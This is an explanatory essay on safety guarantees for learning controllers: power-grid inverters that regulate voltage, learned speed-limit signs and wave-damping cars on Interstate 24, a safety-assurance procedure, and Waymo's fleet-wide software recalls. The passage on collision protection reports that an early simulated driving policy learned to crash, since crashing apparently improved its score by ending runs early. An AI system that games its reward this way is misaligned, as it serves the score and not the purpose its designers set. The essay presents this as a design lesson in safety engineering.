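A real drone has momentum and cannot stop on a square. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, therefore plan continuous paths that obey the robot's equations of motion. The robot visits a new place only if it can also return from there to a region known to be safe. It may measure at any certified place that is still uncertain enough, so it needn't detour to the most uncertain one. The guarantee covers a single robot with known motion and a fixed hazard, and the demonstrations used a simulated car. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns the equations of motion during exploration instead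 of requiring them in advance, using only policies that are safe under a cautious estimate.

If the hazard can change, safety certificates have to expire. Suppose the score at any place can fall by at most 0.05 per second. A lower bound of 0.6 then certifies places within 3 metres at first, within 2 metres after four seconds, and none after twelve. The drone's certified route home also expires, so the drone must turn back before then or keep taking readings. *Resilient Decentralized Ergodic Coverage for Scalable Multi-Robot Systems in Unknown Time-Varying Environments* (2026) has drones revisit places because uncertainty about a place grows while no drone observes it, but it applies this to the map of what is worth observing, not to safety.

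*Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes* (Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano, 2026) does account for safety information going out of date. Its simulated ground robot receives a new scan of the obstacles' outlines every 0.12 seconds and discards each scan after 0.84 seconds. The obstacles move at up to 0.19 metres per second, so an outline can shift by 0.16 metres before its scan is discarded, and the filter adds this to the required distance. The robot kept that distance in every run. The proof assumes that the scans cover every obstacle's whole outline and that the filter can always find a permitted action. The second assumption would be hard to meet among fast drones, because for a neighbour flying at 2 metres per second the same rule adds 1.68 metres, far more than the gaps in the formation flights.

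A speed limit restricts how fast other agents move, but agents that learn can also change how they respond. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) studies agents that adjust their controllers by trial and error. After each trial, all agents receive the same performance score, which must never fall below a threshold. Each agent knows only its own settings and those of its direct neighbours. Those same settings might score 0.9 in one trial and 0.4 in the next because an agent elsewhere has changed its settings. A Gaussian process for a fixed function can't represent this change, so the method adds time as an input and predicts one trial ahead.

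In the model, changes are slow at first, while all the agents are cautious, faster while they explore, and slow again as they settle. The team tested the method in numerical examples and a simulated line of vehicles. The method's confidence bounds hold only if the irregularity of the score, as a function of settings and time, stays within a limit chosen in advance. If an agent out of contact replaced its whole controller overnight, the irregularity could exceed that limit, and the other agents would have no warning before the next trial.

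## Inverters that regulate voltage on the same power line

Devices on the same power line affect each other all the time, whereas drones can keep clear of one another. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Many inverters can also help hold the voltage steady, and each one that does so shifts the voltage at neighbouring houses. Engineers understand this coupling well enough to calculate how strongly each inverter may react and can build that limit into a policy before it starts to learn.

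### How an inverter moves its neighbours' voltage

A distribution grid carries electricity from a substation to customers, usually along lines that branch like a tree. Voltage normally falls with distance from the substation. But on a sunny day, solar panels may feed in more power than the houses use, so current flows back towards the substation and the voltage at the far end rises. The usual tolerance is 5% above or below the nominal value, according to Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*.

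Inverters raise the voltage by supplying reactive power and lower it by absorbing reactive power. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024) describes active power as the power that runs devices, and reactive power as what provides the voltage levels needed to deliver active power. Reactive power flows back and forth with each cycle of the alternating current and delivers no net energy. Active and reactive power share the inverter's capacity. An inverter rated 20% above the panels' peak output, as in the simulations by Wang and colleagues, can supply or absorb only 55% as much reactive power in full sun as at night, even though the voltage is most likely to be too high in full sun.

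Reactive power travels along the line from the substation, so it shifts the voltage of every house that shares part of that route. For small deviations, a good approximation is

$$v = Xq + v_{\text{env}},$$

where *v* lists the houses' deviations from nominal voltage, *q* lists the inverters' reactive power, and *v*<sub>env</sub> is the deviation there would be without any correction. The matrix *X* contains the strength of each inverter's effect on each house. For two houses near the end of the same line, it might be

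$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

One unit of reactive power from inverter A then changes A's voltage by 0.5 percentage points and B's by 0.4. The shared line accounts for 0.4 points of the change at each inverter, and A's own short branch adds the other 0.1 at A.

### Two inverters that overcorrect together

Under the common droop rule, an inverter measures its voltage deviation once per step and sets its reactive power to −*k* times that deviation, where *k* is the gain. Suppose both inverters have a gain of 1.5, and the sun comes out and raises both voltages by 4%.

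If B is switched off, A absorbs 6 units and its voltage drops by 3 points to 1%. At the next step A measures 1%, absorbs 1.5 units, and the voltage rises back to 3.25%. The voltage swings above and below 2.3% and settles there, because each step shrinks its distance from that value to 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of what it was. If both inverters are on, each absorbs 6 units. A lowers its own voltage by 3 points and B lowers it by another 2.4.

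| Step | A's voltage deviation, A alone | A's voltage deviation, both on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | −1.4% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | −4.0% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 9.3% |

If both houses have the same voltage error, it grows to 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 135% of its previous size at each step, much as a line of cars can amplify a slowdown that each car handles well alone. On a real line the swings would stop growing once the inverters reached their capacity, but would not die out. A test could easily miss the problem, because when one voltage is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the inverters' effects on each other partly cancel their own corrections, and the error shrinks to 1.5 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 15% at each step.

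### Why each inverter learns the higher gain

The droop rule never removes a voltage deviation completely. For an inverter alone, the share that remains once the voltage settles is 1/(1 + 0.5*k*), which is 80% at a gain of 0.5 and 57% at a gain of 1.5. A learning algorithm rewarded for small deviations therefore gets more reward by raising the gain. This is safe up to a gain of 2 when the inverter is alone.

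Each inverter still has an incentive to raise its gain when both are on. With both gains at 0.5, 69% of a shared disturbance remains. If only A raises its gain to 1.5, the pair is still stable, and the remaining error falls to 51% at A and 56% at B. B has the same incentive, but if both raise their gains to 1.5 on the same night, the voltage starts to swing, even though each new gain was an improvement when tested against the other inverter's old policy. If B learned after A instead, it would find that any gain above 0.68 caused growing swings and could learn to stay below that.

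Under the droop rule, two inverters with equal gains are stable only if the gain is below 1/0.9 = 1.11. If ten inverters were coupled this strongly, the limit would be 0.24. Real coupling weakens with distance, so the limit would usually fall more slowly as inverters are added.

### Learning without a stability limit

In 2021, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark to test how well general-purpose algorithms could learn this task. It has three simulated networks with 6, 22 and 38 agents, each controlling one inverter, and uses three years of Portuguese consumption data and Belgian solar data. The agents are rewarded for keeping voltages near nominal and using little reactive power.

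Two of the seven algorithms, MADDPG and MATD3, did well on all three networks. MAPPO, which had done well in games, did poorly. The results also depended on how the penalty increased with the size of the voltage deviation, and the best penalty curve was different for each network. MADDPG was not significantly better than hand-set droop control. On a winter day in the largest network, MADDPG moved reactive power in the wrong direction, which increased both the voltage deviation and the power losses.

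*Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) later added a safety constraint to training on the same benchmark, an approach related to the cost budgets for simulated robots. This approach is more defensible for voltage than for collisions, because occasional voltage deviations are tolerable, according to Jin (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*. But a limit on average deviations does not prevent voltage swings that keep growing once they start.

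### Limiting the slope of a learned policy

A more direct solution is to allow only policies that are stable together. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (Shi, Qu and colleagues, 2021) proved that this restriction can be very simple. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) extended the proof to inverters that act in discrete steps.

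Both papers replace the droop rule with an incremental one, in which the voltage determines how much an inverter changes its reactive power:

$$q_i(t+1)=q_i(t)-g_i(v_i(t)).$$

The inverter keeps adjusting until its voltage is back in the permitted band. The stability limit is also different. In the example, a shared error now shrinks to 35% of its previous size at each step with a gain of 1.5, but grows to 125% with a gain of 2.5. A gain learned alone can still be unstable when inverters act together. An inverter alone would do best with a gain of 2, which removes its error in one step, but if three equally coupled inverters all learned that gain, a shared error would grow to 160% of its previous size at each step.

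The function *g<sub>i</sub>* can be a neural network, so its slope may vary with the voltage. Let *w<sub>t</sub>* be the change in the voltages during step *t*, and let *S<sub>t</sub>* hold the average slope of each inverter's function over that change. Then

$$w_{t+1}=(I-XS_t)\,w_t.$$

If both inverters have slope *s*, a change shared by both houses is multiplied by 1 − 0.9*s* at each step, and an opposite change by 1 − 0.1*s*. Both factors lie between −1 and 1 only if *s* is between 0 and 2.22.

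Checking each step separately is not enough when slopes vary, because a sequence of different steps can amplify an error even if each step, repeated on its own, would be stable. Feng and colleagues therefore use a Lyapunov function, a measure of disturbance that falls at every step. Theirs is *V* = *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*X*<sup>−1</sup>*w*, and it changes by

$$V_{t+1}-V_t=-\,w_t^{\top}(2S_t-S_tXS_t)\,w_t.$$

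This is negative for every non-zero *w<sub>t</sub>* if 0 ≺ *S<sub>t</sub>* ≺ 2*X*<sup>−1</sup>, where ≺ is the matrix version of "less than". For two inverters with positive slopes below 4, the condition becomes

$$s_A+s_B-0.09\,s_As_B<4.$$

Inverter A could have a slope of 3 if inverter B's slope stayed below 1.37. But neither inverter can observe the other's slope, so the simplest arrangement is to keep both slopes below 2.22.

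The upper limit rises if the inverters make smaller corrections more often. Feng and colleagues argue that real inverters, which can act thousands of times a second, almost always stay within it. The remaining requirement is that the slope be positive, so that a higher voltage always leads to a stronger downward correction. Engineers can impose this requirement without data about the line, and it also rules out corrections in the wrong direction.

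To enforce the required shape, the team builds each policy from straight pieces that begin at successive voltages outside the permitted band. Training can move the pieces and change their steepness, but the total slope must stay positive. Every policy that training can produce therefore has the required shape, including the bad ones at the start, so the guarantee holds during training.

Voltages are guaranteed to return to the permitted band, but they may still leave it, and there is no deadline for their return. The guarantee covers only places that have a controller. Its proof uses the approximate equation for *v* and assumes that the inverters never run out of reactive power. Every inverter also has to respect the limit. If B came from another manufacturer and had a slope of 3, a compliant slope of 2 at A could make the pair unstable.

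### What the restriction costs

Feng and colleagues compared their method with a tuned straight-line policy and with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm without a stability guarantee. They ran the comparison on four simulated grids, with 500 voltage disturbances on each. The restricted policies brought the controlled voltages back into the band every time. The table shows how many steps this took on average.

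| Grid | Straight line | Restricted network | DDPG, when it succeeded | DDPG failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 nodes, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | About 4% |
| 123 nodes, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 29.1 | About 63% |
| 13 nodes, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 | About 66% |
| 123 nodes, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 | 57% |

The restricted policy therefore seems slower. In three of the four grids, DDPG was roughly two to three times as fast when it worked. The real gap is probably smaller, because DDPG's average leaves out the disturbances it could not handle, which may have been the harder ones. In earlier tests by Shi and colleagues on a 56-node Californian grid, DDPG left voltages out of range in 30–40% of cases. It was also slower overall, averaging 42.9 steps against the restricted policy's 32.0.

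The limit on the slope did not stop the agents from learning together either. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) reports good convergence in experiments with a similar method, even though the inverters interact through the grid. The stability proofs do not imply this convergence.

The condition is restrictive partly because every inverter must meet it using only its own voltage. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) let inverters use their neighbours' measurements wherever a data link exists. The policies then have to meet the slope condition only as a group, which leaves more policies to choose from. The team trained the policies to imitate a central planner's solutions. In simulations of a university campus grid, communication improved voltage control.

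Their rule moves each inverter only a fraction ε of the way to its new setting at each step, and it respects the limits on reactive power. With ε = 1, it is the droop rule. For the two inverters with a gain of 1.5, the theorem by Yuan and colleagues guarantees stability if ε is below 0.71, and a direct calculation gives a true limit of 0.85. Moving more gradually makes the higher gain safe while keeping its smaller remaining error. The theorem guarantees that the voltages settle, but they may settle outside the 5% band if the inverters lack the capacity to correct them.

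### Learning while the line is in use

The inverters in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) use the incremental rule with a constant slope and adjust their own gains during operation. They exchange no messages, but each still follows the exact gradient of an objective for the whole line, as long as customers' and panels' active power stays constant while the inverter collects data.

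In the shortest version of the method, an inverter compares its voltage deviations before and after one correction, *v*<sub>0</sub> and *v*<sub>1</sub>. The gradient for its gain is

$$-2v_0v_1+\lambda k,$$

where λ sets a penalty on high gains. If both deviations have the same sign, the correction was too weak and the inverter raises its gain, unless the penalty outweighs this. If the sign has flipped, the correction was too strong and the inverter lowers it. At a gain of 1.5, A alone would see an error of 1% fall to 0.25% and would raise its gain. With B making the same correction, A sees the error change to −0.35% and lowers its gain. If the penalty is negligible and the disturbance is shared, both gains settle at 1.11, which removes the error in one step. The inverters can do without messages because *X* is symmetric: A affects B exactly as much as B affects A.

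Dong and Cui also prove that voltages stay bounded during learning if every permitted combination of gains meets the stability condition. The bound can be loose. If the two inverters may choose gains between 0.5 and 2, the bound is 60 times the largest disturbance in any one step, so disturbances of 0.1 percentage points would give a bound of 6 points, which is outside the permitted band.

The simulated performance was much better than that. On a 33-node grid, over 30 days of data that included solar panels, data centres and car charging, the average time with voltages out of range was 0.90 minutes a day, compared with 20.77 for the same rule with fixed gains. Better-chosen fixed gains might have closed some of the gap.

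None of these studies tested several learning inverters on a real line. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) ran a learned controller on laboratory hardware, after compressing a large neural network into one small enough for real-time use. The controller handled sudden changes in load, which supports the claim that inverters can run learned policies fast enough. But the experiment tested how an inverter controls its own output, so it doesn't show how neighbouring inverters affect one another.

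### When the grid's layout changes

Operators open and close switches to reroute power, for example to reduce losses. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reviews methods for choosing the grid's layout, including one that learns to coordinate the layout with voltage control. Changing the layout changes the matrix *X*, and therefore the limit on the slope.

Suppose the operator reroutes the two houses through a longer shared line, which adds 0.3 to every entry of *X*. A shared change in reactive power now moves each voltage by 1.5 instead of 0.9, so the limit for the incremental rule falls from 2.22 to 1.33. With a gain of 1.5, a shared error used to shrink to 35% of its previous size at each step, but now it grows to 125%, even though neither inverter has changed its policy. The positive-slope requirement still holds in the new layout, but it is no longer enough to make the error shrink at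 this step length.

If engineers know all the possible layouts, they can use the lowest limit among them. In the example, this slows correction only slightly. With a gain of 1.33, opposite errors shrink to 87% of their previous size at each step instead of 85%. Often engineers don't know the layout exactly. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) addresses this problem with a method that learns during operation.

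Learning after the switch may be too slow. The inverters of Dong and Cui would lower their gains in response to the overshoot, but they hold each gain fixed while they collect data. If they collected data for nine steps, a shared error of 1% would grow to more than 7% before the first adjustment. The stability proof does not cover this case because it assumes the permitted gains are already safe for the new layout.

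## Learned traffic control on a Tennessee freeway

On Interstate 24, southeast of Nashville, engineers trained the policies for two traffic-control systems in simulation, then froze them before using them on real traffic. This kept trial and error off the road, whereas inverters that keep learning on a live power line can overshoot before they adjust. One system sets the speed limits on 67 overhead signs. It started in March 2024 and was still running a year later. The other ran on 100 cars during a test week in November 2022 and tried to damp stop-and-go waves.

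### Signs that decide one after another

The signs stand about half a mile apart along 17 miles of freeway, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, and about 160,000 vehicles use the road each day. Every 30 seconds, each sign sets a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats each sign as an agent. All the signs use the same neural network, which has five inputs: the speed and occupancy of traffic near the sign, the same two measurements near the next sign upstream, and the limit just set by the next sign downstream. Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle covers the sensor.

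This fifth input links the signs. They update in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so a low limit at a queue can lower the limits upstream within one 30-second step, even though each sign receives only local traffic data. The reward favours low limits in congestion, a smooth series of reductions ahead of a queue, and high limits when the road is clear.

The team trained a policy for eight signs on a simulated seven-mile stretch with a busy on-ramp, and assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the limits. Because each sign needs only local information, the team could copy the policy to 34 simulated signs, and then to the road, without retraining it.

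### Masks and guards

The federal manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next where the signs warn of slowing traffic. The reward encourages this but cannot ensure it, so the software masks forbidden actions. The mask removes every limit *a<sup>i</sup>* for which

$$a^i>a^{i-1}+10,$$

where *i* − 1 is the next sign downstream, and the policy chooses among the rest. If the downstream sign shows 30, the only choices left are 30 and 40. The mask works like a very small shield. It can never run out of permitted actions, because 30 is always allowed.

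Three safety guards then correct the result:

1. The speed-matching guard keeps limits close to the actual speed of the traffic. It acts when the policy chooses 30, or chooses 70 in dense traffic, and substitutes the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten. If the policy chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 43 mph, the sign shows 50, or less if the 10 mph rule requires it.
2. The maximum guard lowers any limit above the legal maximum, which is 55 or 65 mph at some signs.
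3. The bounce guard finds any single sign with a higher limit than both its neighbours, such as 30, 60, 50 in the direction of travel, and lowers the middle one.

A later guard can undo what an earlier step ensured. If the maximum guard lowers a sign from 70 to 55, the next sign upstream may still show 70, leaving a drop of 15 mph between them. The 10 mph rule may not apply there, since no traffic is slowing, but such cases are a good reason for the final check that the traffic management centre's own software makes before posting the limits.

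All these rules concern what the signs display. Drivers can ignore a sign, and they can crash under a permitted sequence of limits.

### How often the guards intervened

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 34,032,683 decisions from the first six months. The table covers the signs with a legal maximum of 70 mph.

| Direction and time | Policy's choice stood | Speed-matching guard | Bounce guard |
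|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Westbound, rush hour | 93.0% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Eastbound, rush hour | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% |

The whole-day figures include many quiet hours when 70 mph is clearly the right speed to post. In the eastbound rush hour, the guards replaced about one decision in seven. Across all 67 signs, the guards left the policy's choice unchanged in only 81.3% of westbound decisions and 87.4% of eastbound ones, because the maximum guard corrects the signs with lower legal maximums whenever traffic is light. The policy had been trained as if all signs were alike. The table also counts masked decisions as the policy's own, so it doesn't show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask.

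The simulator did not match the road closely. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the points of one sample must move, on average, to turn it into another. If every speed in one sample is 40 mph and every speed in the other is 50 mph, the distance is 10 mph. They compared ten sets of 1,000 simulated observations with ten sets from westbound rush hours. The simulated sets differed little from one another, the real days differed more, and the differences between simulation and road were the largest. Sensor readings also arrived every 30 seconds on the road but every minute in training.

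The paper calls the policy robust to this mismatch because the guards rarely intervened. That is weak evidence, since signs that always showed 50 mph would never trigger a guard.

### Warnings and crashes

A better test uses the 276 cameras that track individual vehicles along four miles of the freeway. For 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the team reconstructed typical drives from the camera data and picked out every case in which a car fell below 30 mph between two signs. The first of those signs should have shown 30. Under the learned policy, it did in 88.6% of cases, whereas under the older rule-based algorithm it would have in 74.4%. False warnings were about equally rare (1.6% and 1.7%). The older algorithm ran at the same time without posting its limits, so both were tested on the same traffic, though the learned policy had helped to shape that traffic.

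The result depends heavily on using cameras to judge the signs. The learned policy would have scored 98.0% if the team had instead used the roadside radar that supplies the signs' inputs. Because the radar data are averaged, a short slowdown may not show up in those inputs or in a test that uses the same data.

It is less clear whether the signs prevent crashes. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs entered service in June 2023 with the year after, and reported that the crash rate was 26% lower in the later year. They call a sign active when it shows a speed limit below its maximum, and for the earlier year they calculated when the signs would have been active.

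| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% seems to be the 14% fall added to the 12% rise. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. If crashes near active signs would otherwise have risen by 12% too, the signs reduced them by about 24%, but nobody can check that assumption. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. The learned policy controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of the second year, so these figures mostly describe the older algorithm.

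### One learner copied to 100 cars

Drivers can ignore signs that tell them to slow down, but a controlled car that slows down also slows the traffic behind it. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track, where one controlled car damped a stop-and-go wave that human drivers had produced. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the idea on I-24 with 100 Nissan Rogues. Hired drivers steered, while a learned policy influenced the cars' speed.

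The team trained this policy with an algorithm for a single learner. One learning car followed a leader that replayed a recorded drive on I-24, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the learning car. The environment was stationary because no other cars were learning. Training was also fast. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related policy that was trained in about six hours on 90 processors. Members of the team had earlier trained many cars together in a detailed simulation of a Californian freeway, but such simulations run slowly and need careful calibration.

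This shortcut works if the controlled cars are far apart. A car in a single lane mainly affects the cars behind it, and with one controlled car in every 25, the next controlled car meets only somewhat smoother traffic. In a simulated line of 200 vehicles, ten of which ran copies of the policy, each copy reduced the variation in speed further. The copies exchanged no messages, but a central server sent them target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old.

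On the road, the spacing between controlled cars could not be kept as regular as in training. These cars made up about 1% of the data recorded over the whole week in both directions, with a higher share at the busiest times. Two of them could also end up close together, which never happened in training.

### What protected against collisions

The first version of the policy learned to crash in simulation. Its reward only deducted points for fuel use and acceleration, so crashing presumably improved its score by ending the run early. A second version added a penalty for gaps that were too small or too large, but it still crashed. The crashes stopped when the team included the fuel used by the 24 following cars in the reward and had the policy plan further ahead.

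The simulation of an earlier version, which controlled acceleration directly, included a failsafe. It braked at 3 metres per second squared whenever the gap fell to

$$h_{\min}=6\Big[\Big(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\Big)v+1-v_{\text{lead}}\Big]$$

or less, where *v* is the car's speed and *v*<sub>lead</sub> the leader's, both in metres per second. If both drive at 30 metres per second, the minimum gap is 30 metres. That is a sensible margin but not a worst-case guarantee. The follower needs 150 metres to stop, so a leader that braked at more than 3.75 metres per second squared would stop within 120 metres and the follower would hit it.

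On the road, the policy chose only the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control and had no direct control of the brakes. The cruise control kept its own distance from the car in front. The policy received only a signal that a vehicle was within about 80 metres, not the distance itself, which allowed the team to use far more cars. Collision protection came from the manufacturer's system and the human driver, so it did not depend on what the policy had learned. However, factory cruise control tends to amplify traffic waves, which made it harder for the policy to damp them.

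The test week showed why a separate safety layer is useful. On Monday, five cars ran the learned policy, and the software set a speed of 59 mph while cars were standing still. With that setting, only the factory system and the driver could prevent a crash. The final software capped the setting at 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, or at 20 mph if that was higher, so the highest possible setting at a standstill was 20 mph. On Wednesday, the software misclassified some eastbound locations as westbound, and the central server failed for about ten minutes. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all. On Friday, all 100 cars ran the policy and the team recorded no problems. The faults were mainly in the software around the policy, which the engineers were still changing every day.

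### What the traffic data can show

Jang and colleagues could not observe what the same traffic would have done without the controlled cars. Comparing days would not have helped much, because traffic varies from day to day and the weather was bad on Tuesday, when the controlled cars stayed off the road. So they compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. The closer vehicles drove at steadier speeds and used less fuel per second. On Friday, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slow traffic was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres.

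This result is consistent with the cars damping waves, but it has other possible explanations. Vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly on average, and a vehicle that drives 10% slower and burns 10% less fuel per second uses the same amount of fuel per mile. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a controlled car from the effect of where and when it was driving.

The team also estimated fuel use from camera tracks instead of measuring it directly. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) notes that the project's energy results rely heavily on the accuracy of the models used for such estimates, and tests those models on real vehicles. Better models make the fuel figures more reliable, but the comparison is still missing. The savings in simulation are therefore predictions for the road. They are often larger, such as the more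 than 15% that Lichtlé and colleagues report for drives with many waves.

It is also unclear how much the learning contributed. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car with a hand-designed controller, driving in one of four lanes during the same test week, reduced speed oscillations.

### Drivers who adapt to a frozen policy

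A frozen policy is easier to test because the version that runs on the road is the same one that passed the tests. Drivers can also get used to it because it does not change. But it cannot adapt when their habits change.

Suppose drivers learn that a 30 mph sign nearly always means a queue and start braking half a mile earlier. The sensors there measure slower traffic, the next sign upstream lowers its limit, and drivers slow down earlier still. The speed-matching guard would not prevent this, because it compares the limit with the actual speed, which has fallen too.

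The 100 cars face a similar problem because they damp traffic waves by leaving larger gaps, which other drivers may learn to use. Lichtlé and colleagues found less damping in simulation when they added lane changes, but they had fitted the lane-changing model to existing data from I-24. The model could not include habits that drivers might form after months beside these cars, and the one-week test was too short for many drivers to form them.

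The signs have run long enough to look for such changes. At signs with a 70 mph maximum, the policy's choice went unchanged in 93.1% of westbound rush-hour decisions and 86.6% of eastbound ones in the first seven weeks, and in 93.0% and 86.5% over six months. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the longer period includes the shorter one, and the guards react only to certain kinds of limit. Repeating the camera test every few months would be more informative, because it would show whether the warnings still come in time.

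*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) presents another approach, in which the policy keeps adapting after it leaves the simulator. Its simulated wave-damping task varies properties such as the car's mass, drag, engine response and tyre grip. These properties don't change in response to the policy, but drivers' habits can. A policy that adapts on the road also needs a safety argument that covers every version it might become.

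### Approving an update

If engineers retrain a frozen policy, they need grounds for trusting the new version. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, present AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building a safety argument while a learned component is under development. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's task, its surroundings and the safety requirements it must meet.
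2. Turn these into requirements on the policy's behaviour over whole sequences of actions.
3. Plan the training and tests. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers may not see.
4. Train the policy, record the design choices (including the reward), and run the developers' tests.
5. Let the separate team test the policy, especially in situations that are likely to be dangerous.
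6. Test it in the complete system, and keep a log of the sequences of states that lead to errors.

If the policy fails at any stage, the engineers return to an earlier one. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated delivery vehicle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
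| Average time in hazardous zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the team would have to revise its plans. The example supports having separate testers, but its numbers are less conclusive than they look. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of 58%, and a result of 57.6% in 250 trials is compatible with a true rate of 60%. The requirement on hazardous zones also applies to each mission, but the test results include only an average.

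The verification team also used a model checker. The paper's formulas for this check swap the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended requirements, but the error shows that someone has to check the formal rules as well as the policy.

New software for the speed-limit signs already goes through an approval process. A new version first runs for about a month on live sensor data without controlling the signs. It then has to pass an acceptance test with the traffic centre's software before it goes into service. By December 2024, the team had taken 16 releases through this process, including changes unrelated to the policy.

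The month of silent running can reveal software faults, forbidden speed limits and late warnings, but not how drivers would respond to the new version, because they still see the old version's limits. Updating one direction of the freeway first could help, since the signs in each direction form a separate chain. Mixing versions within one direction would create combinations that nobody has trained, because those signs pass their choices upstream. Engineers would have to compare each direction with its own past, as rush hour comes at different times in the two directions.

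The engineers would also need measures that show a change sooner than crash counts do. About 16 crashes a month happen near active signs, and that count typically rises or falls by four through chance, so a 20% rise could go unnoticed for months. Missed warnings and guard interventions occur often enough to compare within days, and the engineers could decide in advance what levels of either would make them restore the old version.

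The guards need the same scrutiny as the policy. For the sequence 30, 60, 50, the formula in the 2024 paper lowers the middle sign to 30, while the one in the 2025 paper lowers it to 50. Both remove the bounce, but drivers would get different warnings, so anyone making a safety argument has to state which version of the guard it covers.

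## Robotaxi fleets that run the same software

Like the speed-limit signs on I-24, which all share one policy, Waymo's robotaxis all run the same driving software. The company, owned by Alphabet, has thousands of driverless cars across more than a dozen US cities and regions. It can learn from the large amount of experience the fleet collects and send a correction to every car within about two weeks. But an error in a new version can also reach every car, and cars that all stop for the same reason can block a city's streets.

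### One release for every car

Waymo says it changes how its cars drive through software releases. Engineers study what happened on the road, change the software, validate the new version and install it in stages. Its recall reports don't mention any car changing its own policy while driving. They also don't state which parts of the software learn from data and which engineers write by hand, so it is unclear whether a given correction involves retraining.

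The clearest example is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, it could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. When this happened, the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

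Waymo installed this release widely in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. All 3,067 driverless cars had the fault. Engineers traced the cause in October and installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November, when some cars still lacked the correction. There were no collisions. Installing software in stages limits how many cars have a new error at first, but it also delays corrections.

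A large fleet finds rare errors quickly, though often only after every car is running the faulty software. Suppose, for illustration, that an error occurs on one trip in 100,000 and each car makes 20 trips a day. A trial group of 50 cars would encounter the error about once every 100 days, and a fleet of 3,000 about once every 40 hours.

A correction can also be inadequate in every car. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the school-bus update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. The cars may pass school buses for several reasons, and the update may have removed only one.

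### A power cut and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop. But sometimes it sends a request to a remote assistant, a staff member who confirms that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer.

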